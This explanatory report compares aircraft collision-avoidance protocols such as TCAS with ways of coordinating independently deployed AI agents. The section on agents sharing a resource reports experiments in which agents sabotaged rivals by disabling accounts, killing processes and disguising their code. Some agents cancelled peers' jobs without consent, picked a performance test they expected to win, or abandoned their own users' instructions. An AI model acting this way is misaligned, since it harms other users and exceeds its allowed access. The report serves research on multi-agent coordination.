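# Decentralized collision-avoidance protocols as templates for coordinating autonomous AI agents

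## What do collision-avoidance protocols do, and why compare AI agents to aircraft?

A collision-avoidance protocol is a set of rules and short messages that keeps separately controlled vehicles from hitting one another when there is no time to consult a common authority. The standard case is two airliners that have come too close, each with its own crew and usually its own airline. An air traffic controller has authority over both, but may have made the mistake that brought them together, and the crews may have less than a minute to act. If both climb, they may still collide, so the equipment on board picks a direction for each aircraft and makes sure that the two directions differ.

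AI agents now share files, budgets and calendar slots in loosely the same way that aircraft share airspace. Someone who asks an AI assistant to book a meeting room cannot see what a colleague's assistant is about to book, and often their own assistant can't either. The aviation industry has worked on its version of this problem since the 1950s and has a long record of what helped and what went wrong.

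### The layers of airspace safety

Automatic collision avoidance is the last of three layers that keep aircraft apart. The first is planning: long before take-off, planners lay out routes and altitudes so that most flights never come near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is separation during the flight. Air traffic controllers issue instructions that hold aircraft a minimum distance apart, and around airfields without a controller, pilots keep their distance by eye. Automatic collision avoidance acts when planning and separation have both failed. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organisation, describes the three layers as barriers.

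*The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, sets out how the layers should relate. The avoidance layer must be independent, so that it still works when the separation layer has failed. The two layers must also be compatible, so that neither undoes the work of the other. And planners may not count the avoidance system when they calculate whether separation is safe enough. Some people had argued that avoidance equipment could pay for itself by letting aircraft fly closer together, but ICAO's concept rejected this. A similar argument could arise in software, where a conflict check at the last step might become a reason not to plan who edits what.

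In practice, though, airborne systems find other aircraft through the same transponders that ground controllers use. These radios answer a query with an aircraft's identity and altitude. GAPPAC (2026), an international industry plan for preventing airborne conflict, calls this reliance on transponders a potential single point of failure that current safety assurance does not fully reflect.

Mid-air collisions involving jet transports have become much rarer since 1970, though it is hard to say what caused the improvement. According to Katz and colleagues, jet transport grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic that is one collision every eight or nine years, so the latest figure is based on very few events. One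 was in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., after nine years without a jet transport collision anywhere in the world.

Katz and colleagues credit better air traffic control, training and procedures along with collision avoidance technology. Airlines didn't widely adopt the airborne system until the mid-1990s, so it cannot explain any improvement in the 25 years before. Private and other light aircraft in the United States, most of which lack such a system, collide about 160 times as often per flight hour as airliners. This difference isn't a clean measure of the technology's benefit, because light aircraft also rely more on their pilots' eyesight and crowd together near airports.

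### Three families of protocol

The airborne system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, they exchange messages so that their advisories point in opposite directions. A newer design, ACAS X, has begun to replace it.

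Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio is the counterpart on the road. Cars broadcast their position, speed and heading in short messages several times a second, and traffic lights and other roadside equipment sometimes broadcast messages too. Each receiving vehicle computes its own response. Some newer message types also include intentions, such as a planned lane change.

Multi-robot safety certificates come from control theory. Each is a mathematical function, computed from quantities such as the robots' positions and speeds, whose sign shows that the system is in a safe state and can stay there. Before a robot carries out a planned movement, its controller changes the movement just enough to keep the sign right. The assurance is a proof under stated assumptions, whereas TCAS relies mostly on testing. Engineers have already put filters that make this kind of correction around language models.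 *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, compares several ways of coordinating groups of machines and finds a real safety guarantee only where the model proposes actions and a certified filter determines what is carried out. The survey describes coordination without a certificate as having the "heaviest usage but lightest analysis".

All three are decentralized in the narrow sense that they have no coordinator during an encounter, meaning no single agent or controller sees every request and decides for all. Central authorities still decide a good deal beforehand. For TCAS and ACAS X, the standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, publish the decision logic as code or pseudocode, and aviation authorities approve each installation. The European Union (2025) requires the equipment on turbine-powered aeroplanes that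 weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. V2X depends on regulators for its radio spectrum, on standards bodies for its message formats and on recognised authorities for its credentials, the cryptographic signatures that show who sent a message. With robots, one team has usually written the controller for every machine, so "decentralized" describes where the computation happens rather than who owns the machines.

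ICAO's 2003 operational concept, which looked about 25 years ahead, proposed going further by making the airspace user responsible for separation by default, unless safety or the system's design called for a separation service. But that was also a plan for a managed system with common rules. None of these examples shows strangers inventing a safe protocol during an encounter.

### Agents with no common operator

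An LLM agent is a large language model that uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human input at each one. A user states a goal, and the agent decides how to reach it, which can involve searching, writing code, sending messages and spending money. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out in an essay on interacting agents that such a system can produce different outputs from the same input. By contrast, every certified TCAS unit follows the same published logic.

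Agents are independently deployed when different users or organisations start them, with different instructions and no common operator. A company that runs fifty coding agents under one supervising program has a coordinator, so it may not need anything like TCAS to coordinate them. Coordination is harder in the case that *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes, where agents on the open internet each serve their own user and gather information, post content and negotiate through improvised channels, with no shared protocol and no way to settle disputes. The paper declines to call this a society. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) argues that autonomous systems must learn to cooperate and negotiate trade-offs even though their makers designed and deployed them separately.

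This can happen even with very simple programs. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts how two booksellers on Amazon used software that repriced the same biology book once a day in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and would have had to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.266 (0.9963 × 1.270589) every day, and within weeks the book cost $23,698,655.93.

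Chiodo and Müller also give a reason to expect more of this: possible interactions grow with the square of the number of systems. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Similarly, according to GAPPAC, the risk of aircraft collisions rises faster than traffic.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Some failures between agents are unlike aircraft collisions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies multi-agent failures first by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and then by whether the agents' objectives agree.

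Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced it with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that training each agent well on its own rule can make the pair worse, because each rule is a convention that works only when the other party follows it too.

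Conflict arises between agents whose goals only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could be changed to help some party without hurting any other. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant correctly understands what its user wants, but it prevents other diners from booking those tables.

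Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want, such as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. Agents that collude may be coordinating well.

Aircraft protocols address miscoordination, the first of these failures. Two crews may disagree about who should be delayed, but neither gains from a crash. Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on one road as having nearly identical goals for the same reason. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, while conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, the aircraft template best fits the failure that is most likely to diminish anyway. It would still be useful when agents have no time to communicate or do not detect that they need to.

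### The parts that might carry over

Apart from the radio and the aerodynamics, a protocol like TCAS has seven parts. The right-hand column below gives guesses at their software counterparts, none of which is established practice.

| Part | In TCAS | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared state | Transponder replies give identity and altitude, and their timing gives range | A common record of who is editing which file, or how much of a budget is already committed |
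| Trigger | The projected time to closest approach and the miss distance both fall below set limits | Two pending actions touch the same file, time slot or money |
| Small menu of actions | Climb, descend, or limit vertical speed | Wait, withdraw, or take another slot |
| Tie-break | The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first | The agent with the lower identity number goes first |
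| Priority rule | Pilots follow an RA over a controller's instruction | A stop from the protocol outranks the user's instruction to proceed |
| Fallback | The system strengthens or reverses an advisory that is not working | Stop and ask a person |
| Test | Millions of simulated encounters, then flight trials | Simulated encounters among agents from different developers |

Some of these look easy to copy. A tie-break needs only identity numbers that everyone can read and nobody can choose for their own advantage. It makes identical parties act differently, which helps with a problem that good reasoning can make worse. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each correctly calculate that two in the morning is the best time to switch on their customers' appliances, and that together overload the grid. Better forecasting would not help, since every company would still arrive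 at the same hour.

TCAS's simple instructions are hard to adapt to software agents. TCAS can keep them simple enough for pilots to follow under stress because nearly every encounter in the air can be resolved by climbing or descending. Software agents have far more ways to act and no obvious equivalent of climbing or descending. Unlike an airliner, they can stop, but if every agent stops to wait for the others, they deadlock.

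### Who has made the comparison

The fullest published version of this comparison uses ships and mentions aircraft in only one line. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), an essay for Tech Policy Press, argues that AI agents need tracking systems, navigation rules and ways to avoid collisions, like those that ships already have. It uses shipping's automatic identification system, which makes a vessel's position and ownership visible, to argue for agent registries, unique system IDs and central incident reports. Chiodo and Müller start with the example of two self-driving cars of different makes, one programmed to veer left and the other right, and also propose registers, licences and monitoring. SIPRI proposes behavioural norms for agents, as a kind of social contract, and neutral sites where models from different companies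 could be tested together.

These are calls for governance, and none specifies a protocol. They are also not fully independent. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, employed both people who wrote the ship essay, paid for SIPRI's essay and published the report by Hammond and colleagues. Katz and colleagues recommend their own field, aviation, as a case study for other safety-critical systems, but they name only ships, road vehicles and spacecraft.

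The aircraft analogy still needs testing, and there is a serious alternative. *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many coordination failures among LLM agents are really concurrency problems, like those that arise when two users write to one database record at once, which databases solved long ago with locks and transactions. That model seems more natural for a shared code repository, because a host holds the files and can refuse a conflicting change. But concurrency control would not have helped the two booksellers, because their programs took turns and every price was a valid entry. An aircraft-style protocol would have needed some measure of how close two prices were to disaster in order to trigger it, and prices have no built-in measure of that.

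## What happens when AI agents share a resource without a protocol?

The booksellers' pricing programs could not discuss their prices, but LLM agents can read a log, see that someone else has changed a file, and write to whoever did it. Several studies from 2026 gave agents different instructions and one server, budget or calendar to share, to test whether they could resolve conflicts without a protocol. The agents sometimes reached a settlement, but they usually did worse than a single agent acting for everyone.

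### Three agents and one server

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports the most dramatic case. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model and told each to rewrite the same Python application, which ran on a shared server, in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

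Every model soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own software as a rival's so it would survive.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds of ending: one agent won by force (for instance, by revoking the others' access), all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or time ran out without a settlement. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Many then removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

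The 98% describes how episodes ended, and some of those truces came after one agent had already locked the others out. A truce also couldn't give all three users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for a test that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win. A collision-avoidance protocol might have revealed the conflict early and prevented the damage, but the agents couldn't have used it to find out which language the application's owners wanted.

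### Avoiding conflict by not sharing

Anthropic also tried agents with a common goal. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. Agents proposed each change as a pull request, which takes effect once merged into the main version. The researchers measured how many requests were merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

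In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. Agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the typical agent stayed in files it had written almost alone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

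Keeping to your own files is a reasonable strategy, similar to flying eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes. It works when the task divides cleanly, as in another of the company's experiments, where 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in open-source software. In the directories that both methods covered, they found flaws about as efficiently as agents working separately. But a game's parts depend on one another, so agents that never touch each other's files can still build parts that don't fit together.

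### Comparing teams with a coordinator

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much is lost by giving each user a separate agent, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. They ran the same scenarios in up to four formations. A solo agent serves one user who has the whole resource, while a coordinator serves all the users. In the other two formations, each user has a separate agent. These agents can message one another in a peer-to-peer team but not in a silent team.

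They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios, usually running 20 episodes for each scenario and formation. They are releasing 74 of them as the benchmark MAMUBench. No scenario had enough of the resource for every agent, but a compromise was always available. The table gives averages for two Claude models, with Opus 5 first in each pair and Sonnet 5 second.

| Environment | Measure of success | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
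| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Four code changes compete for one or two test machines before a release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
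| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a trip booking | Final order honours one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

Teams that exchanged no messages did very poorly in two of the environments. They reached only 7% and 2% of the possible value with the computing budget, and they rarely fulfilled the special request in a group order. At the clinic, though, they matched or outperformed the peer-to-peer teams with four of the five models. On the episodes that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. The clinic's agents could all read and write notes on a patient's record, which may have served the same purpose as messages with less distraction.

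The computing budget is the clearest example of how a team can fail without any hostility. All the jobs start automatically, and in one scenario they need 288 million tokens (the units of text that AI providers bill for) out of a budget of 100 million. Unless someone cancels some jobs, much of the budget goes to jobs that never finish. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole fall. But Paliskara and colleagues found that low participation, late starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs were associated with the larger teams' lower scores.

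Other agents interfered with their peers' jobs, which anyone on the system could cancel. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank a peer's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. I wouldn't read this as a ranking of developers, because the GPT agents ran with more reasoning enabled than the Claude agents, and a Claude model judged whether the peer had consented.

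Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. A user whose job disappeared might not consider this good coordination, even though the group score alone would suggest it was.

In the group orders, the usual problem was timing. In at least 94% of completed orders, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. The agent had often placed the order before the message reached it.

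### What helped

Each environment needed a different remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. The lead improved the score at every team size, both when only the lead could change jobs and when it could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, its team beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. Some of the gain may come from clearer orders, because the lead was told to spend the money where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

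Results from the release deadline support that reading. In the scenario with only one test machine, adding a lead without guidance lowered the share of possible value from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Telling the Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority, without a lead, raised their score to 97%. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% this way, but 95% when they were also told to drop the lowest-priority change at once. That instruction lowered Opus 5's score to 83%. With a lead, the priority order and the instruction to drop the last change, both models averaged 97% over the three scenarios, which is better than the coordinator. These tests had only four or five episodes per scenario, so I trust the large effect of a stated priority but not the finer differences.

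At the clinic, adding three instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both models then did better than coordinators working from the original instructions. The added instructions required agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit with no substitute, act on information that came through another caller, and book before ending the call.

For group orders, the best simple remedy was to have the ordering software block checkout while the agent had unread messages. When the researchers reran failed episodes without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request 46% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 30% of the time. With the check, the figures were 73% and 62%. Reserving checkout for a lead agent had no effect. Letting agents attach notes to each person's order, and requiring each agent to approve its own user's part, brought the figures to 79% and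 72%, though the extra gain could be due to chance.

The researchers also gave the agents written house rules, including one against changing another person's items before getting a message from that person's agent. In new episodes, the team honoured the request more often, 58% of the time instead of 44% for Opus 5 and 61% instead of 37% for Sonnet 5. Yet more than 90% of the edits to other people's items still came before any such message, even though the agents could see the rule. They kept to the checkout rule because the software enforced it.

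### Why more capable models were not always better coordinated

Newer models did better overall, and Mythos 5's truces are the clearest example, but capability and coordination are only loosely related. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and concluded that models "more capable in execution are not necessarily more coordinated". A capable agent can work for longer partly because it gets past obstacles without help. Another agent's changes look like one more obstacle, which it can quickly remove if it has administrator rights and the skill to use them. Anthropic wants agents that finish difficult work unsupervised and also know when to stop and ask, but training them to work unsupervised does not automatically teach them when to stop.

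In some of the clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls, sometimes to different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents tended to book a later day rather than move a routine appointment. A few sentences of instruction removed most of these failures, so the model could evidently do the task but didn't treat it as its responsibility.

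### Pairs of coding agents

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found a similar gap in *CooperBench*, where two coding agents each added a feature to the same software. They chose features that could coexist but often required changes to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

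Letting the agents talk reduced clashing edits but did not significantly improve success. They could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and found that the most common cause was an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as though the partner's work would not exist.

Those agents knew they had a partner, but the agents in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) might not, and each worked for a different developer. On tasks where the obvious solutions to two requests conflicted but one solution could satisfy both, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working separately and unaware of each other succeeded 16% of the time. Six combinations of coding software and freely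 downloadable models showed a similar drop, from 60% to 19% on average, so the problem isn't specific to Claude.

Success rose to 26% when the Opus agents were told about each other and to 20% when they could exchange free-form messages, but either gain could have been due to chance. The best messaging arrangement reached 32%, at about twice the single agent's cost. Agents sent messages early and mostly about the right things, but about a third of the messages were never read, and only a little over a fifth were read before the recipient began editing.

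Taking turns worked much better. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, success rose from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested a system that made agents declare which code they would change before they wrote any, using 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. If the declarations overlapped, one agent waited. Success rose from 23% to 50%, but always taking turns also gave 50%. The system made an agent wait in 97% of runs, including nearly all of those where no conflict was expected. A more selective version blocked about half its runs because agents needed to edit code they hadn't declared, and it did no better than having no system.

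An agreed order, then, helped two agents more than conversation did. This is hard to scale because an agent can't wait for thousands of others. It needs a reliable way to tell which few it should wait for.

### If one coordinator does better, why decentralize?

An organisation that runs all the agents probably shouldn't decentralize their coordination. A company whose agents share a computing budget can appoint a coordinator, or at least state its priorities, and these experiments suggest that it would benefit from doing so. The case for decentralization applies when nobody has the authority to do this.

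*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations have agreed to common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no governing authority. A clinic can instruct its own booking agent but not the assistants that patients bring. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can misjudge which situation they are in, because a system built for human customers changes when a customer starts sending an agent.

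A coordinator also has to see everyone's requests, which rival firms may refuse to share. Mediratta and colleagues add that one agent handling requests from thousands of developers would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. I find this objection less decisive than the coordinator's lack of authority, since large software projects already put finished changes through a central queue. But such a queue only decides when a change goes in, and doesn't have to understand what every developer wants.

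Coordinators also make mistakes. With the computing budget, Sonnet 5's coordinator achieved only a third of the possible value. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 1,379 of 1,702 recorded coordination failures as failures of a moderator or hierarchy. But in more than half of those, the group drifted or kept changing its decisions, which a better moderator might or might not have prevented.

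Whoever controls a shared resource can enforce a few rules on its use, which is a middle course between a coordinator and a free-for-all. The check for unread messages required control over the shopping cart, but not over the assistants or what their users had told them. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of control, such as quotas or prices set by the platform. They don't expect voluntary restraint to last, because an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents take more. Aviation authorities play a similar role. But this approach doesn't cover resources that nobody controls, such as the general level of prices across competing shops. Any rule for those would have to be built into the agents themselves.

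### What the experiments can't show about real deployments

These studies don't show how often agents clash in ordinary use, because the researchers chose or built the tasks to produce conflict. Anthropic based the migration experiment on something it had seen in a real deployment, but doesn't say how often it happened. Public records of software projects may not show how often agents clash either. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) points out that two agents can pick the same task, or repeat a teammate's fix, before there is any pull request to record it.

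The two main studies are also less independent than they look, since Anthropic ran one and its fellowship programme supported the other. In both, the agents sharing a resource were copies of a single model. Assistants from different companies might clash more because they behave differently, or less because they don't all make the same choice at the same time. The simulated users gave scripted replies, whereas a real user whose job had vanished might have phoned a colleague.

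According to Paliskara and colleagues, most researchers can't afford to repeat the work, because running every formation once takes 5.4 billion tokens and about 370 hours if the episodes run one after another.

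## How do two aircraft avoid choosing the same escape?

TCAS has to work out which nearby aircraft are threats before it can choose an escape, much as a coding agent in a large repository has to work out which other agents to wait for. Engineers designed TCAS II, the version that issues resolution advisories, for traffic as dense as 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, nearly all of them harmless. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how TCAS II identifies threats in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011).

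### Finding the aircraft that matters

TCAS queries nearby transponders, usually once a second when another aircraft is close. The altitude in each reply is rounded to 25 or 100 feet, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how fast the distance and the difference in altitude are changing.

These queries use the same frequencies as ground radar, so the units have to limit them. Each unit broadcasts its address every 8 to 10 seconds. The others count these broadcasts to estimate how many TCAS aircraft are within about 30 nautical miles. Each unit lowers its power and query rate as the count rises, without anyone allocating shares. TCAS manufacturers build these limits into every unit, whereas the LLM agents that shared a computing budget had to decide for themselves to limit their use.

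TCAS measures danger mainly in time rather than distance. It divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed, which gives an estimate, in seconds, that engineers call range tau:

range tau = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two airliners, A and B, are flying level at 8,000 feet and heading straight for each other. When they are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, range tau is 3,600 × 5 ÷ 720, or 25 seconds. At altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, that is the threshold for a resolution advisory. Both crews will already have heard "Traffic, traffic" at 40 seconds, when the aircraft were 8 nautical miles apart. This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre.

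A closing speed of 720 knots is unusually high for this altitude. EUROCONTROL gives 500 knots as the limit for TCAS II below about 10,000 feet, and at that speed the aircraft would be about 3.5 nautical miles apart at the 25-second threshold. The rest of the example would be the same, because the later steps depend on the time left, not the distance.

Tau works badly when two aircraft close slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, 25 seconds corresponds to only about 840 feet, which is far too close for a first instruction. TCAS therefore adjusts the formula so that, at this altitude, the range test is met at 0.55 nautical miles or more, however slow the approach.

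There is also a vertical test, and TCAS issues an advisory only if the other aircraft meets both. Vertical tau is the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude:

vertical tau = 60 × altitude difference in feet ÷ vertical closing speed in feet per minute

In the example, the vertical test is met if the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (vertical tau) is below 25 seconds, or if they are already within 600 feet of each other vertically. A and B meet it because they are at the same altitude. If B were flying level 1,000 feet higher, TCAS would not issue an advisory. If B were descending from there at 3,000 feet per minute, vertical tau would be 20 seconds and TCAS could issue one, even if B's autopilot was about to level off at a safe altitude, because TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings. EUROCONTROL traces many apparently unnecessary advisories to this kind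 of encounter.

The thresholds vary with altitude:

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Altitude difference that meets the vertical test | Separation the advisory aims for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 600 feet | 300 feet |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s | 600 feet | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s | 600 feet | 350 feet |
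| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s | 600 feet | 400 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 700 feet | 600 feet |
| Above 42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 800 feet | 700 feet |

Longer thresholds give more warning but also more false alarms. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built several avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have raised so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. Nikolaev's system for coding agents had a similar fault, since it made agents wait even when no conflict was expected.

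### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once B meets both tests, A's unit projects A's path for a climb and for a descent. It assumes the pilots take five seconds to react and then accelerate at a quarter of *g* until they reach 1,500 feet per minute. With 25 seconds left, either manoeuvre would move A about 460 feet before the aircraft pass.

TCAS normally chooses the direction, or sense, that gives more vertical separation. But if one direction would take the aircraft through the other's altitude, TCAS prefers the direction that doesn't, provided that this achieves the separation in the last column of the table.

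The unit then chooses the advisory's strength. Among the advisories with the right sense, it picks the one that changes the flight path least while still achieving the required separation, here 350 feet. If A were already climbing away from B, an instruction not to descend might be enough. But A is level and at B's altitude, so it needs to climb at 1,500 feet per minute.

Engineers later removed some of the gentler instructions. Older units could tell a crew to reduce a climb to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, with the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Some pilots responded by climbing faster. The current version, 7.1, tells pilots to level off instead, which is a larger change than necessary but harder to misunderstand.

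TCAS checks the projected separation every second while the advisory lasts. It can strengthen a climb or descent to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it, or weaken it once the aircraft are far enough apart in altitude.

### What the aircraft tell each other

So far, A's unit has treated B as if B had no TCAS. If B's unit does the same calculation at the same moment, it may also choose to climb.

To prevent this, each unit checks for an intent message from the other aircraft before it chooses a sense. If it has received one, it normally takes the opposite sense. If it hasn't, it chooses a sense based on the geometry of the encounter and sends its own message, which it repeats every second until the advisory ends.

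The message restricts what the receiver can do. A unit that has selected an upward sense sends "do not climb", and the receiving unit determines whether its own aircraft needs to descend or only to stop climbing. The sender doesn't need data on what the other aircraft can do. Some airliners can't climb at the standard rate at high altitude, for instance, and operators can configure their TCAS units never to call for that climb.

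To coordinate, the units exchange only restrictions, a message that cancels an earlier restriction, and some extra bits for checking that the message is consistent, according to Asmar's 2013 MIT thesis, *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*. The units don't share their estimates of where the aircraft are.

Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly before the other and sends a message, and the other unit then chooses the opposite sense. Occasionally both identify the threat at the same time and choose the same sense before either receives a message. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a 24-bit transponder identifier that should be unique to each aircraft, then reverses. According to EUROCONTROL, the rules forbid the aircraft with the lower address from reversing to break a tie. If both could reverse, two aircraft that had chosen to climb might both switch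 to descending and be no better off.

Suppose that A has the lower address and that both units choose to climb:

| Time left | Distance apart | Aircraft A (lower address) | Aircraft B (higher address) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 s | 8 nautical miles | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 25 s | 5 nautical miles | Chooses climb, sends "do not climb" | Chooses climb, sends "do not climb" |
| About 24 s | 4.8 nautical miles | Keeps its climb advisory | Reverses to descend, sends "do not descend" |
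| 20–22 s | 4.0–4.4 nautical miles | Pilots begin to climb | Pilots begin to descend |
| About 12 s | 2.5 nautical miles | 350 feet of separation reached: "Level off" | 350 feet of separation reached: "Level off" |

The last two rows assume that the crews respond on schedule, within five seconds of a first advisory and two and a half seconds of a reversal. B's crew hear an instruction to climb and, about a second later, "Descend, descend NOW", probably before they have started to climb. The one-second delay comes from a similar tie that Asmar simulated.

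Asmar knew of no case up to 2013 in which two coordinating TCAS aircraft issued incompatible advisories. This claim is about the messages and the tie-break, not whether pilots always followed the advisories.

### Which aircraft leads?

Katz and colleagues describe the scheme more simply. In their account, the aircraft with the lower address leads by choosing first and sending a restriction, and the follower then chooses a compatible escape. Read literally, this contradicts the FAA's account, in which the first unit to identify the threat chooses first, whatever its address.

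Asmar's description reconciles the two. The lower-address aircraft is in charge, but if the other aircraft has already issued an advisory, the lower-address aircraft's first advisory must be compatible with it. The address therefore settles ties. It also determines which aircraft can change the plan later. If the geometry changes after the first advisories, the lower-address aircraft can reverse the sense of its advisory, and the other must follow. Only one such reversal is allowed per encounter.

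Deferring to whoever acted first makes sense because that crew may already be manoeuvring, and a reversal would waste the height it has gained or lost. Asmar simulated a version of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, in which the leader ignored the follower's earlier choice. Three changes, including making the leader respect that choice, together cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half.

The fixed order also has a drawback. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) explains that an early proposal for improving reversals could help in only half the cases of one known problem, because the lower-address aircraft controlled the choice of sense. Version 7.1 includes a later form of that proposal.

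### How much risk does this remove?

The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near-collision here means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated the ratio from 500,000 simulated encounters modelled on US radar data.

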